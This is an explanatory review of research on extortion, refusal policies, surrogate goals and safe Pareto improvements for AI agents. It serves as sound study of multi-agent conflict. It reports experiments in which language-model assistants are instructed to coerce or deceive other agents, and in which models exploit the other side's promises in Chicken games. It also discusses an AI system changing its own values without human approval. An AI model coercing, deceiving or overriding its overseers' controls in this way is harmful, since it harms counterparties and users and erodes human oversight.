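Linsefors divides the hard case into a fair trade and a threat to call the trade off. A refusal policy can use this division, because the agent can pay the fair price and resist the threat instead of accepting or rejecting the whole proposal. But the agent has to know the fair price, which the payoffs do not determine.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried several times to find a definition that needs no judgment about fairness. One attempt, *Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail*, was unsuccessful. His later *extortion and trade negotiations* uses the game tree described earlier, whose conditions refer to what would have happened without a threat.

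Under that definition, whether a demand counts as extortion depends on what would have happened without it, so we again have to specify Nozick's baseline. Suppose a seller values a vase at $9, a buyer values it at $1,000, and the seller insists on $900. If there would otherwise have been no sale, the buyer gains $100 by paying, so the demand isn't extortion. But if they would otherwise have agreed on $500, the demand meets every condition for extortion. Paying $900 leaves the buyer $400 worse off. If the buyer refuses and the seller keeps the vase, both are worse off than with a sale at $500, and the seller would rather lower the price than keep the vase.

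*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* tentatively links the default to spending fewer resources purely as a means to some other end. This test handles costly threats well. Alice would spend $100 on advertisements only to influence Bob, so her plan departs from the default, while a seller who keeps a vase spends nothing. In the hard case, the proposer gains from the act itself, so the act belongs to the default. But Alice could get around the test by creating the delegate described earlier, whose only goal is to advertise against Bob, because that agent would value the advertising for its own sake.

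An agent choosing a refusal policy may find it more useful to ask whether it would gain by being known never to accept proposals of this kind. If Bob were known never to leave, Alice would have no reason to threaten him or to build a delegate to do it. But if he were known never to pay for bread, he would get none. In the hard case, an agent known never to pay would lose 100, while one known to pay at most 2 might have to pay only 2.

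This test can disagree with moral judgment. If the slave owner would keep beating the slave whatever the slave's reputation, the slave is better off accepting the proposal, even though it wrongs him. The test also makes almost any price above the seller's minimum look like a threat, because a customer known to pay only the minimum would often get the goods at that price. An agent that applied the test to every purchase would be trying to take the whole gain from trade, and would clash with any seller doing the same. To avoid that, the agent still needs some view of what division is fair.

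### Why threateners might leave a known refuser alone

An agent known to refuse more often than the threshold g/(g + c), which is one time in eleven in the blackmail example, gives a threatener no reason to make a threat. But if a threat arrives anyway and is certain to be carried out, refusing leaves the target worse off than conceding.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects from the moment of choice onwards. A target that follows it concedes, and a threatener that foresees this makes the threat. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may also be running elsewhere, such as in the threatener's model of the target. If the procedure outputs "refuse", so does the model, and the threatener leaves the target alone. Updateless decision theory reaches a similar result because it chooses whole policies in advance. Under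 both functional and updateless decision theory, the target accepts a worse outcome when a threat does arrive, because the policy of refusing makes threats rare.

The argument depends on how well the threatener can read the target. Suppose a threatener identifies the target's policy correctly with chance r and otherwise mistakes it for the opposite, and that it always follows through. A target that always refuses then receives a threat with chance 1 − r and loses h. One that always concedes receives a threat with chance r and loses d. Refusing is better if

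(1 − r)h < rd, which gives r > h/(h + d).

The threatener has to be right more than five times in six in the blackmail example, and more than ten times in eleven with the $500 button. A refusal policy is therefore much better suited to an agent whose code or record others can inspect than to one that meets strangers.

An agent may not need an unusual decision theory to benefit from refusing threats. DiGiovanni points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory can commit itself in advance, because a visible commitment causes others to treat it differently. He argues that competition favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them well, but doesn't similarly favour agents that refuse when nobody could have known they would. A reader replied that an agent that commits itself in all such situations is effectively following the rival theory. DiGiovanni answered that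 the two still differ when the other side can't observe the commitment. This exception matters for refusal policies, because a target that refuses an opponent who couldn't have known about its policy suffers the harm with no chance to deter it.

A policy of judging each threat on its merits has the opposite weakness. In one experimental prompt, Oesterheld and colleagues told a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. Their examples of ineffective threats include threatening an immortal being with death, demanding $10 billion from someone with an average income, and warning a manufacturer that a protester will stop watering his own houseplants. The model can safely ignore such threats. But a threatener that had read the prompt would know what makes a threat effective and could expect the model to give in to one.

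### Refusing only some of the time

An agent can make threats against it unprofitable without refusing every one. In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky suggested refusing just often enough that an unfair demand gains nothing. A simple example is a game in which one agent proposes how to divide 10 and the other can accept or reject. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder considers 5 each fair and the proposer proposes to keep 6. If the responder accepts with probability a, the proposer gets 6a on average, which is less than 5 when a is below 5/6. The responder therefore accepts with probability just under 5/6, so that the proposer would have done slightly better by proposing an even split.

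| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The refusal rate in the table follows the same formula as the blackmail threshold, g/(g + c). By keeping 6 instead of 5, the proposer gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 5 if it doesn't, so g = 1, c = 5 and the rate is 1/6. A responder that rejected every unfair proposal would give the proposer an even stronger reason to be fair, but would get nothing whenever a proposer was unfair anyway.

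In the blackmail example, the target can remove the threatener's profit by refusing just over one threat in eleven. It then loses about 2.73 per threat on average, compared with 2 if it always concedes and 10 if it always refuses. The target does much worse in the $500 button example, where it has to refuse two threats in three to make them unprofitable. It then loses $7,000 per threat on average, compared with $1,000 if it always pays. Partial refusal adds little to the target's losses only if the threatener loses a lot by harming the target, compared with what it could gain.

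It also requires the target to know the threatener's payoffs, which gives the threatener a new reason to lie about them. If a threatener in the blackmail example convinces the target that it would lose 100 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, the target thinks that refusing one threat in 101 is enough. The threatener then gains about 0.89 per threat on average. Exaggerating this loss would normally make the threat less believable, but not if the threatener has visibly bound itself to carry it out. A cautious target should therefore refuse more often than its best estimate suggests, and a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs has little basis for conceding at all.

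### Losing less when ideas of fairness differ

When an agent rejects proposals at random, each rejection wastes all the gains from a deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had earlier suggested a less wasteful approach, in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

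His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents that can read each other's code would get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. If one agent insists on a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9, the other should refuse, because agents that accept such deals will be offered more of them. But if the first agent honestly believes that 12 each is unfair to it, the second can accept a deal that gives 10 to itself and 11 to the first agent. Both then get more than 8, and the first agent still gets less than the 12 it could have accepted.

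In the division of 10, the responder could accept the proposer's split of 6 and 4 if the proposer threw away slightly more than 1 of its own share. The proposer would get just under 5, as it would on average under random refusal, but the responder would get 4 for certain instead of an average of 3.33. But the responder has to consider the proposer's alternatives, because a smaller deal may not leave the proposer worse off overall if it can make the same deal with someone else.

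Armstrong replied with a simpler rule, in which each side names the division it considers fair and receives the share that the other side's division gives it. If the first side names 6 for itself and 4 for the second, and the second names 5 each, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. Neither can raise its own share by claiming more, but neither loses anything by naming a smaller share for the other, so each can threaten to do that. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making each further step away from the fair division a little worse for the side that asks for it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes his idea, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

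All these methods require some prior idea of a fair result. Yudkowsky assumes one and calls it magical. Agents lose more from random refusal the more they disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes it deserves 8 and the responder believes the proposer deserves 5, the responder rejects more than three proposals in eight, although neither is trying to exploit the other. The agents could reduce this loss by revising their ideas of fairness after each rejection, but an agent that does this too readily will teach others to reject its proposals.

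### When refusal fails to deter

Some agents will make threats whatever the target's policy is. They may misjudge the target, be unable to read its policy, or have committed to the threat before learning the policy. An agent may also go ahead because it sees its demand as a fair offer that any reasonable agent would accept.

The table shows how much the target loses under each of three policies in the blackmail example, depending on how many threateners ignore the target's policy. The other threateners make a threat only if they expect to profit. Both kinds carry out their threats if the target refuses.

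| Share of threateners that ignore the policy | Always concede | Refuse just over 1/11 | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One in five | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Half | 2 | 1.36 | 5 |
| All | 2 | 2.73 | 10 |

*Average loss to the target for each threatener it meets.*

Always refusing is better than always conceding only if fewer than one in five threateners ignore the policy. Refusing one threat in eleven is better than always conceding until more than 11 in 15 threateners ignore the policy. With the $500 button, the limits are one in ten for always refusing and one in seven for partial refusal, so partial refusal adds little protection there.

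These figures treat the share of unresponsive threateners as fixed, but targets' policies affect how many agents find it worthwhile to threaten blindly. A blind threatener loses 10 each time if targets always refuse, and almost exactly breaks even if they refuse at the threshold. If some other targets always concede, blind threats become profitable. If half the targets always concede and a threatener cannot tell which, the other half have to refuse at least two threats in eleven to remove the profit. If more than ten targets in eleven always concede, the rest can't remove it even by refusing every time. Yudkowsky raised the same concern about his bargaining rule in 2013, saying that the penalty for unfair demands had to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents would not make them worthwhile.

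Refusal can't deter a threatener who gains by punishing. The extorter with twenty targets, for example, gains more from each punishment than it loses by carrying it out. A state that enforces its tax laws is in a similar position, since it punishes one evader partly to keep others paying. An agent that counted fines as threats and refused to pay them would not deter the tax authority. Most people would call the tax legitimate, so demanding it would not be a threat by the standard of what is owed, but the agent has the same reason to pay either way.

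### Would capable agents all refuse unfair demands?

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy deters only opponents that adapt to it, so he argues that it would prevent conflict only if nearly all agents able to enter serious disputes adopted it independently.

He sees little reason to expect that. Two agents can endorse the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a dispute, which evidence they notice, and what shortcuts they take. Capable agents may converge on the best way to solve an engineering problem, but the best way to bargain depends on the other party. An agent whose opponents have mostly given in will have learned different habits from one whose opponents have mostly refused. Agents may also gain enough power to enter dangerous disputes before they have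 become good at bargaining.

He makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's gradual concessions. Suppose an AI with human-friendly aims, "Friendly", proposes the procedure to an AI with alien aims, "Clippy", which is confident that Friendly would back down without it. Clippy declines, because once it agreed, Friendly would know that a disagreement could no longer lead to disaster, and might demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

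One reader answered that agents can avoid excessive demands without reasoning alike. An agent might simulate its opponent and find that the opponent would reject such a demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand can likewise hope that others will see its commitment and adjust to it. He added that insisting on fairness against everyone is risky if some agents might already have made such commitments.

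Partial refusal partly addresses that last point. In the blackmail example, it cuts the average loss against a committed threatener from 10 to 2.73. It also leaves the threatener with no profit, so an agent has a reason to commit blindly only if it expects to meet enough targets that concede more readily. DiGiovanni's argument then depends on some agents expecting this, rightly or wrongly, and on some minding conflict so little that even a high refusal rate won't deter them.

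The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, because fair demands are compatible with a wider range of opponents than aggressive demands are. But he argues that the existing arguments don't justify confidence that they always will. The figures above support that caution most strongly where threateners lose little by carrying out their threats and the harm to the target is large, because the target then has to refuse often to deter anyone and suffers badly each time deterrence fails.

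## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to something harmless

A target that refuses threats suffers the full harm each time deterrence fails. To limit that harm, a principal could give its agent a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to make threateners aim at something the principal does not care about. This would not change how likely the target is to give in. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

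Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that fears death threats and gives itself a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the aversion makes no difference in ordinary life. But someone who wants the agent's money can now threaten to make one, and if the agent refuses and the threatener goes ahead, nobody dies.

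Oesterheld and colleagues use burned money instead of a sphere, which makes it easier to match the cost of the real threat. In Alice's quarrel with Bob, the arrangement works like this:

1. Bob has his agent treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on advertisements against him.
2. Alice checks that the agent really will respond this way.
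3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. Carrying out this threat would cost her as much as the advertisements, and the threat is just as likely to work.
4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves. If it refuses and Alice follows through, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

In the blackmail example, suppose the target receives a threat in half of its encounters and refuses 10% of these threats, and the threatener always follows through.

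| | Share of encounters | Target's and threatener's payoffs, real threat | Target's and threatener's payoffs, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Target concedes | 45% | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
| Target refuses | 5% | −10, −10 | 0, −10 |
| Average | | −1.4, −0.05 | −0.9, −0.05 |

The target's average loss falls from 1.4 to 0.9, while the threatener's payoff stays the same. (It is slightly negative because a 10% refusal rate is just above the threshold of 1/11, so this threatener has misjudged its target.)

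The remaining loss of 0.9 comes entirely from concessions, which a surrogate goal does not prevent. The reduction in loss grows with the harm. If h were 1,000 and the target still refused one threat in ten, a surrogate goal would cut its average loss from 50.9 to 0.9. Baumann is mainly concerned with such extreme outcomes, and he suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences against extortion.

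The threatener still wastes 10 when it carries out a surrogate threat. Baumann mentions a bolder version, in which the principal would welcome the surrogate event. For instance, Bob's agent might try to prevent Alice from giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

### Getting the threatener to switch

If Bob's agent responds the same way to both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal then meets more resistance, so Bob suffers real harm more often.

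Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting one, aiming the punishment at the original goal. If it made them more attractive, threateners would make them more often. The balance is hard to strike because the difficulty and risk of making a threat depend on its target and change over time. Death threats are illegal, for example, while making a platinum sphere is not, and better mining could make platinum cheap. Using burned money as the surrogate avoids the problem of changing prices, but the sum still has to reflect the legal and reputational consequences of doing real harm.

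When both sides know all the costs, a tiny advantage is enough to make the threatener switch to threatening the surrogate goal. But each side usually has private information, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. His later model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) focuses on what only the threatener knows about its costs, such as damage to its reputation.

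Suppose we extend the blackmail example so that carrying out the harm costs half of all potential threateners 8 and the rest 12. The target cannot tell the two groups apart and refuses 10% of threats. A low-cost threatener gains 0.1 on average from making a threat, while a high-cost one would lose 0.3. Only the low-cost group therefore makes threats, and the target receives them in half its encounters.

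A surrogate threat that costs 10 changes nothing, because the low-cost group still prefers to threaten real harm and the high-cost group still stays away. To get the low-cost group to switch, the target has to respond to a surrogate threat that costs just under 8. But that threat is profitable for the high-cost group too, so both groups make it. The target no longer suffers real harm, but it faces twice as many threats, and its average loss rises from 1.4 to 1.8. With these numbers, the target benefits from the switch only if the harm is greater than 18. Surrogate goals are therefore better suited to threats of very severe harm than to ordinary commercial pressure.

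A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to put the most pressure on the target. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### Making the goal believable

Alice will switch only if she believes that Bob's agent would give in to a threat to burn money. She has good reason to doubt it, because once she makes the threat, Bob will want to overrule his agent. In the blackmail example, the principal loses 2 if its agent concedes to a surrogate threat and nothing if it refuses. With a real threat, the principal would have to weigh that loss against a possible loss of 10. A surrogate goal therefore needs stronger protection against the principal's interference than an ordinary policy of giving in does.

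If Alice doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, she threatens the advertisements, and Bob's agent responds as it would without a surrogate goal. Baumann concludes that a target whose surrogate goal is not believed is no worse off than if it had none. This holds only if the target hasn't also made its agent more resistant to real threats.

Observers normally learn what an agent wants by watching what it does. If an agent regularly avoids danger, for example, that is good evidence that it values survival. But a well-designed surrogate goal should not affect the agent's ordinary behaviour, so it leaves no such evidence. Bob could demonstrate the goal by having his agent spend a little money campaigning against the burning of banknotes, but that would waste the money. Baumann would prefer to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers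 a weaker form of proof, commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards.

Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, raised a different objection. An agent that truly cares about the sphere has a reason to protect this new goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes. He adds that an agent following updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals, because it could adopt the policy of treating both threats alike.

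### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, the safeguards that DiGiovanni wants developers to install. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, require a safe Pareto improvement to leave no party worse off than in the original game, however that game would have gone. The parties can therefore agree to it without predicting the original outcome. This helps in Chicken, where two players who each expect to win would both reject an agreement to toss a coin.

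In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. By default, both raise armies, because a country with an army can overrun one without. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries could instead agree to leave their armies at home and send only their leaders to make any demands. They would also tell their delegates to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

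| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same game of Chicken in both cases, so they should play it the same way. The only difference for the countries is that a clash now gives each 1 instead of −3. If each delegate makes the demand one time in four, as in the mixed equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. As long as the delegates play the same way in both cases, neither country can lose by the change, however often they make the demand.

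Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would be overrun. With a surrogate goal like Bob's, only one side has to change its agent's instructions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral change.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a delegate that knows nobody will die in a clash between leaders may take more risks, regardless of its instructions.

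Even if both assumptions hold, an arrangement that improves on the default may not be the best one available. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the original justification does not explain why the parties would choose the safe improvement over some third way of playing.

### Saving the money as well

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for more arrangements of this kind. Their players settle a dispute through a symbolic copy of the game. The players each write down a move, then reveal what they wrote, and binding commitments determine what they do next.

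One version recovers the value that a conflict would have destroyed. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay 24 to an outside investor. Each still ends up with −9, so the stakes are the same as in the original game.

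The investor buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, both dare in one game out of 36. The right is then worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. If the investor pays that full amount and the drivers share it, their combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could earn together. But the drivers must be able to pay the 24, and they must not let the sale influence how they play.

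Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Symbolic games in which the players could pay each other offered safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did. But allowing payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could bargain over how to divide the gains.

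### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries cannot assign probabilities to how their delegates will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask what agents would do if they could assign these probabilities and chose whatever they expected to work best. These agents play a program game, and each agent's program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

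In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in. If their programs can renegotiate, the assistants can make the same demands and still fall back on slot 3.

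DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well with a program that renegotiates as with one that doesn't, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This addresses the worry that accepting a fallback would weaken an agent's bargaining position.

The agents still have to choose the same fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program proposes. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each agent is willing to include a fallback that gives each side at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the earlier Chicken table, that is −2, the payoff for yielding to a firm opponent. Two agents that would have crashed for −10 each could instead crash with a one-in-five chance and otherwise both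 yield, for an expected payoff of −2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents may do no better than this minimum.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

A language model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tested how closely models could match their responses to harmless threats with their responses to real ones. They built 101 scenarios, each with several versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its online directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

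The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario. They measured how often it gave in to the real threat without a surrogate goal, then compared this with how often it gave in to the burning threat under each of four methods.

| Method | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one |
| Fine-tuning | Further training teaches the model to answer burning threats as it would answer real ones |
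| Three steps | The model detects a burning threat, translates it into the matching real threat, and responds to the translation |
| Three steps with fine-tuned translation | The same procedure, with a model that has had extra training in translation |

In the three-step procedure, the model handles each step in a separate conversation. The conversation in which it decides whether to give in contains only the translated threat, with no indication that the original was harmless.

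Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. This ranking was the same across models, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on the stronger GPT-4's.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. The procedure changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5% if the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if they did not. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more of the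 questions.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about newer ones. The models also needed a lot of guidance. In preliminary runs, some seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the basic prompt to correct both problems. Even then, GPT-3.5 gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios under the three-step procedure, because it often refused to translate the threats.

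The scenarios also specified which threat the model received, so the experiment tested only the target's behavior, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it.

### Disputes with more than two responses

Each model in the experiment could only give in or refuse, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real targets have other options. For example, Bob might respond to a threat of negative advertisements by preparing a positive campaign of his own. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, a positive campaign would have nothing to counteract, so it is unclear what Bob's agent should do as an equivalent response.

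Threats can also affect several people. If Alice's advertisements would hurt Bob's suppliers too, the suppliers might press him to give in, but they have no reason to care if she burns money. Baumann gives the example of a death threat, which also puts pressure on the target's relatives. If the relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threatener may prefer the original threat because it affects the whole family at once. The relatives could coordinate their surrogate goals, but each might then be tempted to choose one that attracts fewer threats.

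For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring whether other agents can extract as much from the target with surrogate threats as with real ones, rather than looking for a matching response to every threat.

### How early choices could rule these arrangements out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that highly capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. Its 2026 research agenda addresses the risk that people or AI systems will first make choices that prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

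The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the system itself would have to judge whether a change in its values qualified and whether all the humans were unreachable. An error in either judgment could defeat the purpose of the rule.

Making decisions in the wrong order could also remove the incentive to use these arrangements. If a principal sets its agent's refusal policy knowing that it will later add a surrogate goal, it has good reason to make the agent refuse everything, because refusal will no longer lead to any harm the principal cares about. A threatener that foresees this will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten real harm. If the agent instead adopts the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own policy, it has no such reason to refuse more often, because it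 is as averse to burned money as to real harm. Surrogate goals may therefore have to come before any other bargaining commitments.

Renegotiation raises a similar problem. If two agents in the Chicken table know that a clash will leave them with −2 each, standing firm is never worse than yielding, and it is better if the other side yields. Both may then stand firm every time and get −2, although they would have averaged −2/9 in the original game's mixed equilibrium. The improvement is safe only if the agents' demands stay the same. The Center therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two possible conditions. An agent might have to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, or whatever it believes about whether the other side will.

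The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to write a checklist of warning signs for developers. It reports informally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. It acknowledges that failures may appear in only a small fraction of tests, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones. It also acknowledges that warning AI systems against hasty commitments could delay the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require.

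## How current AI systems make and answer threats

In some experiments on threats between language models, researchers tell a model to coerce another agent and measure how well it does. In others, they set up a conflict in which coercion is one option and see whether the model chooses it. The first kind shows what an owner like Alice could get a model to do. A model that makes threats in the second kind might do so against its owner's wishes.

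### Chicken without a threat

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, gave 15 language models 1,535 high-stakes situations, each with the payoff structure of a small two-player game. GPT-5.1 wrote the situations as stories based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The models read each story from both sides, without a payoff table, and chose an action for each side.

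The benchmark counts a result as a success if it gives the two sides the highest possible total payoff. On average, the models succeeded in 61% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 77% of the 379 Chicken scenarios and 47% of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios.

| Model | Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Success in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
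| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% |

A high Chicken score can come from self-interest rather than goodwill. DeepSeek V3.2 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it succeeded in 87% of the Chicken scenarios. A purely self-interested player could easily do the same, because defecting is always the better choice for the individual in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while standing firm in Chicken risks a crash. In the mixed equilibrium of the Chicken table given earlier, two self-interested players both yield in 64 games out of 81, or 79%. The benchmark's payoffs vary from story to story, so its scores aren't directly comparable with this figure, but caution alone could produce a score like 77%.

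The score can also hide successful coercion. In many of the Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is the same whether both sides yield or only one does, so the benchmark counts a one-sided victory as a success. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of the game, the total is 6 either way. If both drivers swerve, they get 3 each, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

A model that readily yields is also an attractive target for threats. Two copies of a model that yields 19 times in 20 would almost never crash. But with the payoffs in the earlier table, an opponent that knew this rate would get 0.45 on average by standing firm and −0.1 by yielding. The benchmark's main scores come from models playing themselves, so they leave out most of this danger. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average success rate fell by six points, and most of the loss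 fell on the most cooperative models.

The researchers also added text to the scenarios to encourage cooperation, and tested six models. Some texts described a binding contract between the two sides, and others an exchange of messages. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models that read that the other side would swerve often exploited this by going straight.

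Without being told to, these models behaved like the best-reply program described earlier, which stands firm against any program it expects to yield. Promising such a model that you will give way is therefore risky. Telling the models that the other side has committed to going straight would better test how they answer threats, but these texts were meant to promote cooperation. The most effective text introduced a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, and it raised the success rate across all the games by 31 points.

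The models' choices also depend on how the game is described. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. When the researchers presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as numbers without a story, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. A negotiating agent that receives its principal's interests as a list of numbers may therefore be less accommodating than the main scores suggest.

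All the games in the benchmark are symmetric, and both sides move at once. No game gives only one side the power to harm the other, as in blackmail, and neither side makes a demand.

### Agents told to coerce

*Inter-Agent Influence* includes a negotiation in which one side makes demands. Two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their users. The first assistant scores 1 for the time it most wants, 0.5 for another time that suits its user, and 0 if the time is costly for its user or the talks fail. In the baseline runs, the researchers told it to negotiate fairly. In other runs, they told it to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and for coercion they also gave it tools to impose costs on the other assistant.

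Assistants that negotiated fairly got their preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Those told to coerce got it in 53.5%, but another 44.7% of their runs ended without a meeting. The last column of the table below gives the highest average score possible with these percentages.

| Instruction to the first assistant | Preferred slot | No meeting | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
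| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

An assistant that settled for an acceptable slot every time would score 0.5, so coercion gained very little on average. Compared with a compromise, insisting on the preferred slot gains 0.5 if the other side gives in and loses 0.5 if the talks fail. With g and c both equal to 0.5, the threshold from the blackmail game is one half, so insisting does better than compromising only if the other side refuses less than half the time. The talks failed just under half the time.

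The effect of the instruction to coerce varied greatly between targets. Across 18 pairs of models, it significantly raised the first assistant's score in nine and lowered it in seven. Most of the failed talks involved one target, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers describe a pattern in which such a target offers a compromise, the first assistant holds out for more, and no meeting takes place, which leaves both users worse off.

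This target behaved much like an agent with a refusal policy, and it suffered the loss that such a policy brings when the opponent ignores it. Its compromise offer should have deterred a threatener that adjusted to it, since 0.5 is better than nothing. But the first assistant had been instructed to get its preferred slot, and it often kept insisting.

The figure for failed talks may be too high because runs with the coercion instruction had a limit of eight turns instead of the usual twelve, and some pairs might have reached a deal with more time. Coercion also looks more effective against this baseline than it would against ordinary hard bargaining, because the assistants in the baseline runs were trying to be fair.

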